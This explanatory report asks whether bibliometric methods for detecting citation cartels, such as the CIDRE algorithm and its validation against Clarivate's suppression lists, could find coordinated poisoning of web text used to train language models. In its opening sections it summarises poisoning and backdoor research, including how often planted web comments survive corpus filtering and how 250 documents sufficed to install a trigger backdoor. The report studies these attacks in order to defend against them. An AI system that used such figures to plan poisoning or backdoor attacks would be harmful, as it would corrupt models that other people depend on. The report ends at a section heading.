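# Can Citation Cartel Detection Find Coordinated Poisoning of Web Training Data?

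## What are citation cartels and data poisoning, and why compare them?

A citation cartel is a group of journals or authors that cite one another far more than their subject and size explain, to raise their metrics. Data poisoning means placing content where a language model will train on it or retrieve it, to change what the model says or does. Cartels occur in scholarly publishing and poisoning mostly on the open web, but both can depend on one party producing many items that look independent. Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, have spent more than a decade building tools to detect such groups among journals. This report asks whether those tools could also work on web text.

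### The impact factor and how journals inflate it

That is usually the impact factor, roughly the number of citations that a journal's recent articles collect in a year. Clarivate, the analytics company that owns the Web of Science citation database, publishes it each June in the Journal Citation Reports. The 2026 edition has metrics for 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). The formula, from Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), is a simple fraction:

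> impact factor for 2025 = citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024

A journal that published ten articles and reviews in those two years, and received eight citations to them in 2025, has an impact factor of 0.8. Citations to its 2019 papers don't count. Anyone who wants to raise the number therefore has to direct citations to papers from a two-year window, which leaves a recognisable pattern.

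The journal's size also matters, because a few dozen well-aimed citations can transform a small journal's impact factor but would barely change a large one's. Clarivate no longer counts citations to or from retracted papers, and its guide illustrates the change with two journals. The first has ten items and loses two citations, so its impact factor drops from 1.0 to 0.8. The second has 1,015 items, loses four of its 4,810 citations, and stays at 4.7.

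Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help choose journals for a citation index. Many institutions now treat it as a sign of a journal's quality, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows retractions and research misconduct. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) point out in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* that it also affects readership and subscriptions. Editors therefore have a reason to try to raise it. The *International Journal of Surgery* required authors to cite certain reporting guidelines, according to Retraction Watch's news round-up *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Those citations inflated the journal's impact factor and made it more attractive to authors and readers. Submissions may plummet if a journal loses its impact factor altogether.

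The crudest method is self-citation, where a journal cites itself heavily. This is fairly easy to spot because only one journal is involved. Citation stacking involves at least two journals. A donor sends concentrated citations to a recipient, which inflates the recipient's impact factor. Kojaku and colleagues describe a case that drew attention in 2011, in which two papers in different journals raised a third journal's impact factor by 25%. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog on scholarly publishing, uses "citation cartel" as the informal name for stacking. But stacking is a pattern in the numbers, while a cartel is a group with a purpose, so it is useful to keep the terms separate.

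Clarivate responds to the pattern. When a journal's citations fall well outside the normal range for its subject, the company withholds the impact factor for one year, which it calls suppression. The journal stays in the database, and its publisher can appeal. For stacking, Clarivate looks at

- the donor's share of all the recipient's citations,
- the donor's share of the citations that count towards the recipient's impact factor,
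- how far the exchanged citations bunch in the two-year window,
- and whether single items in the donor journal cite the recipient almost exclusively.

It exempts new journals, whose citations bunch in recent years for innocent reasons. It also reports its findings "without accusations of wrongdoing".

Suppressions are rare. Retraction Watch counted four in 2023 and 17 in 2024. There were 20 in 2025, and Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) attributes 16 of them to self-citation and four to stacking. Those four journals form two donor–recipient pairs. In one pair, 31% of the citations counted in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology* came from the donor, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution*, and 83% of the donor's citations to the recipient fell inside the impact factor window. The figures for the other pair were 17% and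 87%.

### Journals as a graph

Checking pairs of journals one at a time will miss a larger ring, so researchers represent the whole literature as a graph. Each journal is a node. An edge runs from one journal to another if the first cites the second, and its weight is the number of citations. A community is a set of nodes more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the graph.

Dense links alone are weak evidence of manipulation. Journals in the same field cite each other heavily because they write about the same things, so Kojaku and colleagues warn that a method that looks only for communities will flag innocent journals. A detector also needs a null model, which is a statistical estimate of how many links two nodes would have without manipulation, to compare with the observed number.

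Take six imaginary journals, three in botany (A, B and C) and three in economics. All are the same size, and each gives 100 citations a year to the other five. If size were all that mattered, every journal would give 20 to every other. But botanists mostly read botanists. Suppose that an honest botany journal gives 44 citations to each of its two neighbours in the field and four to each economics journal. Journal A does something different:

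| Citations from A to | Expected from size alone | Expected from size and field | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 44 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 8 |
| each economics journal | 20 | 4 | 4 |

With the size-only null model, even two botany journals that aren't colluding look suspicious, with 44 citations against an expected 20. When the model also accounts for field, the honest pairs no longer look suspicious, but the 36 extra citations from A to B remain. Kojaku and colleagues built their detector, CIDRE, on a null model that accounts for both size and field.

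An excess of citations may have an ordinary explanation even when it looks like flagrant stacking. CIDRE flagged a group of four crystallography journals, two of which had cited a single paper in a third 594 times. Without the group's citations to that paper, the third journal's impact factor would have been 22% lower. The paper describes software that crystallographers commonly use, and the two citing journals told authors who used the software to cite the paper.

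Iztok Fister Jr of the University of Maribor, who helped design an earlier detection algorithm, told Retraction Watch that the line between a research community and a cartel is often very thin. In his view, an algorithm can identify candidates, but experts then have to read the papers. Experts can do this for a handful of journals, but it is much less clear that they could do it for web pages.

### How web text reaches a language model

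Text from the web gets into a model's answers by two routes.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from a crawl, an automated process that saves copies of web pages. Developers strip out menus and page code, discard pages that fail language and quality tests, remove duplicates, and train on what is left. Much of the field uses a single public archive, Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open corpus, and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

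Poisoning by this route requires getting planted text through all those steps. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments left on other people's web pages would get through. They replaced the real comments on saved pages from Common Crawl with planted ones, then ran the pages through the processing that Dolma 3 uses. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page gets planted text into the corpus.

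That is low, but an attacker may not need many successes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

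At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because the campaign is far larger on the web than in the finished corpus. The figure of 250 comes from a gibberish backdoor, so it may not apply to an attacker who wants to shift opinions. Graf and colleagues tested opinions with planted text that favoured one company over a rival. The models' preferences shifted toward the favoured company, but later training on clean instructions removed much of the effect, and more of it in the larger models.

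The other route is retrieval. Many systems run a search when a user asks a question, pick a few documents from a retrieval corpus, and give them to the model with the question. That corpus may be a company's files, an encyclopedia or the live web. An attacker poisons such a system by planting a document that the search will pick for the targeted question and that will sway the answer. Because no training run is involved, the effect can begin as soon as the search can find the document, and it should end when someone removes it. Poison from pretraining is harder to undo because the model has already learned from it and may have to be retrained from scratch.

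### What the two problems share

On both routes, the attacker has reason to use many documents and make them look unconnected. Ten apparently separate sites making the same claim are more persuasive than one, and some copies will get past a filter that catches others. Coordinated content means documents like these, whether they come from one operator or several acting together. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, is a suspected real case.

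Inspecting documents one by one is a poor defence against this. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, at the end of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors in AI models, that it is impractical for any single organisation to vet public training data fully. Poisoned documents may also pass inspection. In their simulation, Graf and colleagues found that the filters passed 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of natural ones, a difference they did not consider significant. Adding a filter that removes duplicate documents did not change how many comments survived, presumably because each planted comment sat on an otherwise different page.

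A cartel poses the same difficulty. Any one citation from A to B might be reasonable, so the evidence is how many there are and what else A failed to cite. If coordinated web content leaves a similar excess of connections, comparing the graph of those connections with a good null model might reveal the coordination even when no single page would.

The analogy has a weak point, though. A cartel has to publish citations to raise an impact factor, and those citations are also the evidence against it. A poisoner benefits from the text itself, so the attacker can choose whether the planted pages link to each other.

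### Why rare offences are hard to detect

Any such detector will also flag innocent items, and three quantities govern how much that matters. The base rate is the share of all items that are guilty. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are guilty. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the share of guilty items that the detector catches, then

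> precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The 2025 Journal Citation Reports covered 22,249 journals, of which Clarivate suppressed 20 (Clarivate, 2025). If those 20 were the only guilty journals, the base rate would be about 0.09%. A detector that caught all 20 with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag 222 innocent journals, so its precision would be 20 out of 242, or about 8%. If the targets were only the four journals suppressed for stacking, precision would fall below 2%. For at least half of the flags to be correct with all 20 as targets, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1,100 innocent journals.

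A detector that sounds accurate can thus be useless when manipulation is rare, and 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would be far rarer than suppressed journals. The question is whether the graph methods that find citation cartels can also find coordinated content planted on the web to influence language models. The answer depends on whether such content leaves a signal on the web that could serve the same purpose as excess citations, and whether hiding that signal would hinder the attacker.

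## How does a citation cartel detector work?

Kojaku and colleagues built a detector called CIDRE, short for "CItation Donors and REcipients". It estimates how many citations each journal should send to every other journal, tests which pairs exceed the estimate, and joins those pairs into groups. The following example shows the arithmetic with two invented journals, A and B.

Kojaku and colleagues used data from Microsoft Academic Graph, a bibliographic database covering 48,821 journals, to build a separate network for each year from 2000 to 2019. The edge from journal i to journal j has weight Wᵢⱼ, the number of citations that i's papers made that year to papers j published in the previous two years. Only these "window citations" can raise j's impact factor for the year. In the invented example, A makes 400 window citations, 120 of them to B, and B receives 300 in all.

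### Estimating the normal number

The null model is a degree-corrected stochastic block model. It groups journals with similar citation patterns into blocks, which roughly match research fields. It then describes random networks that preserve, on average, the number of citations between each pair of blocks and the number that each journal makes and receives. Preserving each journal's totals is the "degree correction", which stops large journals from looking suspicious merely because they are large.

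If journal i belongs to block u and journal j to block v, the expected number of window citations from i to j is

> λᵢⱼ = Lᵤᵥ × (oᵢ ÷ Oᵤ) × (rⱼ ÷ Rᵥ)

where

- Lᵤᵥ is the number of citations from block u to block v,
- oᵢ is the number that journal i makes, and Oᵤ the number that all the journals in its block make,
- rⱼ is the number that journal j receives, and Rᵥ the number that all the journals in its block receive.

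The model divides the citations between two blocks, or within one, among the journals in proportion to how many citations each journal makes and receives. Suppose journals A and B belong to the same block, whose journals make 3,000 window citations and receive 3,000, with 2,250 of them staying inside the block. A makes 400 of the 3,000 and B receives 300, so the expected number from A to B is 2,250 × (400 ÷ 3,000) × (300 ÷ 3,000) = 30. The observed number is 120, four times the expected number.

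Kojaku and colleagues fitted the blocks once, to all 20 years combined, and then calculated λ separately for each year. Citation numbers grow over time, so a single average for the whole period would have made recent citation counts look excessive. Pooling the years probably also helps because a scheme that lasts a year or two has little influence on which journals end up in which block.

The model learns what is normal from the same data that contain the manipulation, a weakness that matters for any other use of the method. A's 120 citations to B are part of the 400, the 300 and the 2,250, so they raise the model's estimate of the normal number. In a large field the effect is negligible. But a cartel that accounts for many of a small block's citations would partly hide itself, and one that formed its own block might go undetected.

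The blocks also vary from one fit to the next, because the fitting procedure is partly random. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, rebuilt CIDRE on OpenCitations, an open citation database, and fitted the block model to the same network six times. The fits produced between 2,131 and 2,912 blocks. The groups that CIDRE then found varied less. The typical overlap in their membership between fits was 0.85, where 1 means identical.

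Even rough blocks are much better than none. Mohasel Arjomandi used CIDRE's test to flag individual journals that receive too many excessive citations, first with the fitted blocks and then with all journals in one block, so that the test accounted only for journal size. The single-block version flagged 3.4 times as many journals.

### Testing for excess

CIDRE treats the citations from i to j as excessive if they meet two conditions. The first is that more than half of all i's citations to j that year, including those to older papers, fall in the two-year window. If A also makes 30 citations to B's older papers, then 120 of its 150 citations to B, or 80%, are in the window, so the pair meets the first condition.

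The second condition is that the number of window citations is too high to be a chance result. CIDRE assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when the average number is known. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one:

> pᵢⱼ = 1 − Σ λ^w × e^(−λ) ÷ w!

The sum runs over every w from 0 to Wᵢⱼ − 1. For A and B, with 120 citations against an expected 30, p is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

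CIDRE sets λ to the model's estimate or 1, whichever is larger. Most pairs of journals are almost unrelated, and if the model predicted 0.001 citations between two of them, a single real citation would look highly unusual. With the floor at 1, p falls below 0.01 only if there are at least five citations.

A plain cut-off of 0.01 would still let through many honest edges, because CIDRE tests every edge in the network and some will be unusually heavy by luck. It therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard remedy when someone runs many tests at once. This ranks all M edges from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the largest rank ℓ at which

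> p ≤ 0.01 × ℓ ÷ M

CIDRE accepts the edge at that rank and every edge with a smaller p-value. If the null model is right, chance should account for no more than about 1% of the accepted edges on average.

That 1% accounts only for luck, so it is not a false positive rate for misconduct. The crystallography journals that told authors to cite a software paper produced a real excess with an innocent cause, which no significance test can distinguish from misconduct. The Poisson assumption is also shaky, because citations don't arrive independently when one article contains many of them. In 2019, according to Kojaku and colleagues, a single paper in *Crystallography Reviews* cited 124 recent papers from *IUCrData*.

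### From pairs to groups

CIDRE now discards every edge that failed the test and gives each journal two scores. In both formulas, the sum runs over the other journals j in the group, and h is 1 for an excessive edge and 0 for any other:

> donor score of i = Σ Wᵢⱼhᵢⱼ ÷ oᵢ
>
> recipient score of i = Σ Wⱼᵢhⱼᵢ ÷ rᵢ

The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing window citations that are excessive and go to other members. A's is 120 ÷ 400 = 0.30. The recipient score is the share of a journal's incoming window citations that are excessive and come from other members. B's is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40.

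Both scores count all 120 citations, even though the model predicts 30 of them. This can exaggerate the problem between large journals. If the model predicts 1,000 citations and the actual number is 1,200, the difference is statistically significant, and both scores count all 1,200.

CIDRE starts by treating the whole network as one group. It removes any journal whose donor score and recipient score are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of that journal's neighbours, and repeats this until there are no more journals to remove. The remaining journals form separate clusters, each connected by excessive edges, so that every journal in a cluster is linked to the rest directly or through others. CIDRE reports a cluster as a group if it has at least 50 window citations between its members. A and B both score above 0.15 and have 120 citations between them, so CIDRE keeps the pair.

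The repeated removal can make CIDRE miss a pair in which a large journal cites a small one excessively. Suppose journal C makes 10,000 window citations and sends 200 of them to D, where the model expects 20, and D receives 500 in all. D's recipient score is 0.40, the same as B's. But C's donor score is only 0.02, and C receives no excessive citations, so CIDRE removes it. D then has no donor left in the group, so its score falls to zero and CIDRE removes it too. Mohasel Arjomandi traced CIDRE's failure to detect two real pairs on Clarivate's lists to this step.

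CIDRE runs without labels, meaning known examples of manipulation. However, Kojaku and colleagues based the 0.15 threshold on known cases, because every recipient that Clarivate had suspended for stacking had received at least 15% of its citations from its donors. They applied the same threshold to donors, for which it has no such justification. A user with too many groups to inspect can raise the threshold to keep only the tightest ones.

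Little in the calculation is specific to journals, and Kojaku and colleagues suggest trying it on manipulated ratings in online shops and social media. According to PyPI's *Python package for the CItation-Donor-REcipient (CIDRE) algorithm*, the software accepts any weighted or directed network and an optional list of communities that the user considers innocent. The package omits parts of the published method, so Mohasel Arjomandi had to add the two-year window condition and the minimum of 50 citations to match it. Anyone who applied the method to another kind of network would need a substitute for the window and a way to decide which communities were innocent.

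### Why dense groups are the wrong target

Kojaku and colleagues also tried the apparently simpler method of running an ordinary community detection algorithm and inspecting the smallest and densest communities. They tested Leiden, Infomap and the block model itself, and each found at least three times as many groups as CIDRE. They counted a group as a match if at least two of its journals, making up at least half of the group, belonged to a single group that Clarivate had suspended. None of the algorithms produced a match. In the best case, 1.2% of a community's journals belonged to a suspended group.

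The communities may have been too large to match the suspended groups, which had fewer than five journals. Kojaku and colleagues therefore capped Leiden's communities at five journals and set the block model's average community size at three, but the best overlap rose only to 8.7%.

In the invented example, three-quarters of the citations in A and B's block stay inside it, so a community algorithm will group A and B with the rest of their field. If forced to report smaller groups, it splits the field into subfields, most of which are honest. It does not distinguish a pair that cites each other four times as much as expected from a pair that cites each other heavily because both publish on the same narrow subject. The block model therefore fails as a detector, but it is useful inside CIDRE as the null model.

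### Fixed rules and shapes

An older proposal does without a null model. Fister, Fister and Perc (2016), in *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, looked at authors instead of journals. They defined a cartel as a group of authors who cite each other disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject. To find one, they linked a network of papers to a network of authors and searched for pairs that satisfied a simple rule:

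> citations from author 1 to author 2 ≥ 10, and citations from author 2 to author 1 ≥ 10

Fister and colleagues wrote the rule as a database query in two versions, one for pairs of authors who have written a paper together and one for pairs who haven't. They consider cartels without joint papers harder to detect, because nothing else in the data shows that the two authors know each other.

The rule needs no labels, but it leaves out the most useful part of the definition, the comparison with other authors in the field that "disproportionately more" requires. The query applies the same threshold of ten to everyone. Two prolific researchers in a small specialty could easily exceed that threshold over a career without any arrangement, and a donor who gets no citations back would never appear. Fister and colleagues mention that a ratio could replace the fixed number, but they tested the query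 only on an artificial network, so their report that cartels were easy to find is weak evidence about real ones.

Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues (2018), in *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals*, studied a real network of citations among 2,621 computer science journals. They removed the lightly cited journals and the weak links, then counted the following patterns in what remained.

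| Pattern | Definition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-loop | a journal cites itself | 361 |
| Mutual citation | two journals cite each other heavily | 123 |
| Chain | each journal exchanges citations with the next in line | 56 |
| Triangle | three journals all cite each other | 24 |
| Mesh | four or five journals all cite each other | 11 |
| One-way flow | several journals cite one that does not cite them back | 43 |

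(They use "citation cartel" for the one-way flow alone, which is a narrower sense than the usual one.)

This search doesn't need labels either, and the shapes are easy to explain to an editor. But they are also common among honest journals. *Pattern Recognition* and *Pattern Recognition Letters* cite each other because they are sister journals on the same subject. The *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* got 86% of its citations from itself, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of other acoustics journals.

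They therefore looked at timing as well. They recalculated each impact factor without the partner's citations and treated a sudden rise that depended on those citations as a warning, especially if the partner had also begun to publish many more papers. One of their main examples is CoRR, which sent a surge of citations to *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* between 2005 and 2011 while its own output was growing quickly. The two also shared authors and editors. But CoRR, the Computing Research Repository, is a collection of preprints, not a journal. Researchers post drafts there and publish the finished papers in journals such as the *Transactions*, which could easily explain the growth, the citations and the shared authors. So a pattern search that accounts for timing can still go wrong if the people running it misunderstand what one of the nodes is.

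### Learning from examples

Another approach is to train a model on examples of manipulated and normal citations so that it learns to tell them apart. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* with a system called GLAD, which judges one citation at a time. They define a citation as anomalous if the two papers differ in content, the citation has no clear purpose, and the citing paper contains too many citations that reflect relationships.

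GLAD first turns each paper into a list of numbers, using its abstract and its position in the citation network. A graph neural network, which is a neural network designed for linked data, then blends each paper's numbers with those of its neighbours. GLAD also records eight facts about the citation itself, such as

- whether the authors have worked together or at the same institution,
- whether the cited author has cited the citing author before,
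- what share of the citing paper's references go to the cited journal,
- and whether the surrounding sentence gives a clear reason for the citation.

A classifier combines all this and labels the citation as anomalous or normal.

This method needs two sets of labels. To train the part that recognises a citation's purpose, postgraduate students sorted about 1,100 passages into six categories, and they agreed only moderately. The final classifier needs known manipulated citations, which are much harder to get. Liu and colleagues built their set around eight papers, which gave them 300 anomalous citations out of 4,718. Five of the papers were retracted articles from a stacking case centred on the journal *Cell Transplantation*. The other three came from CIDRE's published results, and one of those is the crystallography software paper. GLAD was therefore trained to classify innocent citations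 to that paper as manipulated.

Its reported accuracy is 91.3%, its reported precision is 96.8%, and it reportedly caught 85.4% of anomalous citations. These figures can all be correct only if about half of the test citations were anomalous and about 2.8% of the normal ones were wrongly flagged. In the full set of 4,718 citations, where 6.4% are anomalous, the same classifier would have a precision of about 67%. If one citation in a thousand were anomalous, its precision would be about 3%.

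Newer systems use graphs with more kinds of node. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) look for suspicious citation groups in a mixed graph of journals and papers, according to Mohasel Arjomandi's survey of the field. Such a graph can link a strange pattern between journals to the papers responsible for it. But it doesn't supply examples of manipulation, so a classifier trained on it faces the same shortage of them. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) avoids the need for examples by screening its mixed graph with interpretable measures, and lists CIDRE-type detectors as a future addition.

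A network can also learn without any labels for manipulation. *Spotting Suspicious Academic Citations Using Self-Learning Graph Transformers* (2023) hides some citations and trains a network to restore them from the text and the remaining links. This teaches the network which citations are predictable, but a surprising citation may be manipulated or may just be unusual and useful.

Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the missing labels with labels of citation intent, which are easier to produce. They used a language model to label 205,897 computer science citations by intent, such as using a method, giving background or merely being ceremonial. They then trained a smaller model on those labels, and its labels matched the larger model's in 77.5% of test cases. Finally, they divided 500,000 papers into communities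 and ranked these on six measures, including how many internal citations each had compared with the number expected and what share of those citations was superficial.

Gupta and colleagues' top-ranked community has 1,079 papers and 254 times as many internal citations as expected. The expected number accounts for how many citations each paper makes and receives but not for its field, so any specialty looks extreme. A field that makes and receives 0.4% of all citations, and keeps half of them internal, would have 125 times the expected number without any manipulation. The other evidence against the community is that 64% of its internal citations are superficial, but Gupta and colleagues count background citations as superficial, and by that standard so are 58% of all the citations they classified. They offer the ranking as a list for people to check, not as a finding of misconduct, and they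 did not test it against known cartels.

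## How often do cartel detectors find real cartels?

Two tests of CIDRE against real cases have produced very different results. In the original validation, Kojaku and colleagues found that it detected 12 of 22 groups of journals that Clarivate had suppressed. In November 2026, Mohasel Arjomandi ran it on a different database, and it detected none of 15 donor–recipient pairs. The difference seems to come partly from the data and partly from the kind of citation stacking involved.

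### The original validation

Nobody has a complete list of citation cartels, so Kojaku and colleagues used Clarivate's suppressions as a stand-in. Clarivate had reported 46 donor–recipient pairs by 2019, and merging the pairs that shared a journal left 22 groups. CIDRE found 184 groups in citation data for 2010 to 2019, averaging four journals each.

CIDRE matched 12 of the 22 journal groups that Clarivate suspended, while the community detection algorithms matched none. It found ten of them before Clarivate did, and seven in more than one earlier year. It detected none of the groups more than a year after their suspension. This is decent evidence that CIDRE was detecting something real, since the excess citations disappeared after the journals lost their impact factors. The test wasn't fully independent, though, because the 0.15 threshold came from the same suspended journals.

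Missing data caused several of the ten misses. For three groups, Microsoft Academic Graph contained no citations from the donors to the recipients. The evidence for another group came from two papers that the journals later retracted and the database omitted. When Kojaku and colleagues added those papers back, CIDRE found the group.

The larger problem is what else it found. Clarivate had not suspended 159 of the 184 groups. Kojaku and colleagues sorted these by applying a series of checks in order:

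| First check that the group met | Groups |
|---|---|
| One paper or one author made over 20% of the group's citations | 93 |
| One paper or one author received over 20% of them | 19 |
| Two of the journals shared an editor | 26 |
| None of these | 21 |

Some of the causes are plainly innocent. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and the one for 2015 had 42 pages, 40 of them references. All 119 of the journal's citations to seven other literature journals came from that bibliography. Without them, each of the seven journals' impact factors would have been at least 57% lower.

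Other groups look worse. Clarivate listed no stacking in the 2019 data, but CIDRE found seven groups. One consisted of two mathematics journals with the same chief editor. In 2019, 52 papers in the first journal cited recent papers in the second, and 107 of the citing papers' 126 authors had never cited the second journal before.

Another of the seven centred on the *International Journal of Surgery*. Two sister journals required submitting authors to cite one guideline paper in it, and went on to cite that paper 483 times. Without those citations, the *International Journal of Surgery* would have had a 20% lower impact factor. The crystallography group arose from the same kind of requirement, but in this case an author of the guideline was also an editor of the journal that benefited.

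Seven years later, Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) reported that three such guidelines had supplied 3.4 points of the journal's 2022 impact factor of 15.3. According to Retraction Watch, Clarivate stopped indexing new content from the journal and five sister titles a week after that report, although it gave content quality as the reason. The publisher has since dropped the citation requirement, Retraction Watch (2026) reported. Anyone scoring CIDRE against the suppression lists would have counted this group as a false positive.

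### Why the 2026 audit found nothing

Mohasel Arjomandi used the January 2024 release of OpenCitations, which contains 1.96 billion citations, to build yearly networks covering 85,437 journals. Clarivate's lists for 2015 to 2023 identify both the donor and the recipient in 20 cases. Both journals were in the data for 15 of these. CIDRE detected none of the 15 pairs with any of the eight block model fits tested, and no journal from those pairs appeared in any CIDRE group for the relevant year.

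In some cases, the donor's references were missing or the pair had too few citations to qualify. But CIDRE also missed two pairs from 2023 that had good data.

| | *Optik* to *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* | *Environmental Science and Pollution Research* to *Climate Change Economics* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donor's citations to recipient in the two-year window | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Recipient score | 0.83 | 0.32 |
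| Donor score | 0.057 | 0.035 |

Both edges pass CIDRE's test for excess, and both recipients score far above the 0.15 threshold. But the donors are large journals, and these citations are too small a part of their output for either donor's score to reach it. CIDRE therefore removes the donors, which cuts the recipients' scores to zero, and then removes the recipients too, as it did with the invented journals C and D.

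The obvious repair is to lower the threshold for donors and leave the one for recipients alone. Mohasel Arjomandi tried four lower values, and CIDRE still detected none of the 15 pairs. Instead, its groups grew:

| Donor threshold | Journals in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (as published) | 28 |
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 163 |
| 0.02 | 656 |
| 0.01 | 3,056 |

A chain of excessive edges can form a group, so a large journal that stays in the network can connect separate clusters. At a threshold of 0.05, *Optik* and the Ukrainian journal both remain, but in a group of 13 journals. At 0.02, three of the 2023 pairs are in a single group of 345, too large to be much help to an investigator. A web version of CIDRE could have the same problem with a huge, mostly legitimate platform that links to a few planted sites.

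CIDRE does better when the journals are small. One of its groups in the 2015 data contained exactly *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and one in the 2017 data contained exactly *Liver Cancer* and *Digestive Diseases*. Clarivate suppressed all four journals for stacking in those years. Neither pair counts towards the 15 because the spreadsheet that Mohasel Arjomandi used for those years lists journals without pairing them.

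However, Clarivate did name donors when it released the 2017 results. A table in The Scholarly Kitchen gives *History of Economic Ideas* as the source of 56% of the counted citations to the *European Journal of the History of Economic Thought*. The score of zero therefore leaves out some known pairs from a year in which CIDRE had at least one success. The score is a bit harsh as a measure of CIDRE overall, but it is the relevant number for finding recent cases with open data.

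### Testing the recipient alone

Since the statistical test worked on the two well-covered pairs and the grouping step lost them, Mohasel Arjomandi kept the test and dropped the groups. The recipient-centred version flags a journal in a given year if

- at least 15% of its incoming window citations are excessive,
- and there are at least 50 of these excessive citations, not counting self-citations.

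It doesn't matter how small a part of the donor's output they are.

This version flagged 12 of the 30 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking. Two of the 12 were the recipients in the table above, which had inspired the change, so a fair count excludes them and gives 10 of 28, or 36%. The version also flagged 3.4% of all journals with at least 20 window citations in at least one year. Listed journals were therefore 10.5 times as likely to be flagged as journals in that larger group, a ratio called enrichment.

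Part of that is due to journal size. A journal with fewer than 50 citations can't have 50 excessive ones, so the test flags none of the smallest 30% of journals, and few listed journals are that small. Mohasel Arjomandi therefore compared each listed journal with ten unlisted ones of similar size. The test flagged 7.1% of these, which leaves a five-fold enrichment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.9).

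Five-fold enrichment is a real signal, but the list of flagged journals is still long. In this comparison, 3.4% of the 29,611 journals is about 1,000 over nine years. Clarivate had listed 12 of those for stacking. Some of the rest may be cases Clarivate missed, but nobody has checked them all.

A much simpler rule does nearly as well. It drops the null model and uses only the top donor, the other journal that supplies the most window citations. The table compares two such rules with the recipient-centred test, excluding the two journals that inspired it.

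| Rule | Share of all journals flagged | Listed journals flagged (of 28) | Enrichment | Enrichment after matching for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient-centred test | 3.4% | 10 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Same test, only flags that appear with all seven block models | 2.3% | 9 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| Same test, all journals in one block | 11.6% | 14 | 4.3 | not reported |
| Top donor supplies at least 43% | 3.4% | 3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
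| Top donor supplies at least 15%, and at least 50 citations | 3.0% | 7 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

The 43% rule does badly because a tiny journal can easily get 43% of its citations from one place. The rule's size-matched figure of 5.0 is almost meaningless because it is based on three listed journals and has an interval from 0 to 30. Lowering the required share and adding a minimum of 50 citations fixes most of this problem. The resulting rule found seven listed journals and the test found ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

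The block model clearly improves the recipient-centred test, because putting every journal in one block more than triples the number of flags and adds only four listed journals. But a simple rule with two thresholds, applied in a spreadsheet, gives most of the same benefit, which slightly weakens the case for null models. The two methods flag largely different journals, so it may be worth running both. Any graph detector built for the web should be compared with a similarly simple rule.

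### Can a flag come before a suppression?

The test flagged eight of the listed journals in years before their first listing. It flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed that journal in the 2023 data. In four of those five years, the largest source of excessive citations was *Information Sciences*, which Clarivate later named as the donor. The test flagged *Panminerva Medica* and *Minerva Medica* three to four years before their listings.

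Looking back like this makes a detector seem better than it is, because with about 1,000 flagged journals, some will end up on a list by chance. Mohasel Arjomandi therefore also ran a prospective check, fixing the set of flagged journals for 2015 to 2023 before looking at Clarivate's lists for the 2024 and 2025 data. Here, a journal counted as flagged only if all seven block models flagged it.

Those lists had eight new stacking journals, and the test covered six of them. It flagged one of the six, compared with 2.3% of the other journals. The flagged journal was the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, which the test had flagged in 2022. The rate among the six is 7.4 times the rate among the others, but with a single hit the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.13). The citation data also stopped in 2023, so the test could not have caught a scheme that started later. The check neither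 confirms nor undermines the earlier result.

### Missing citations and misleading ones

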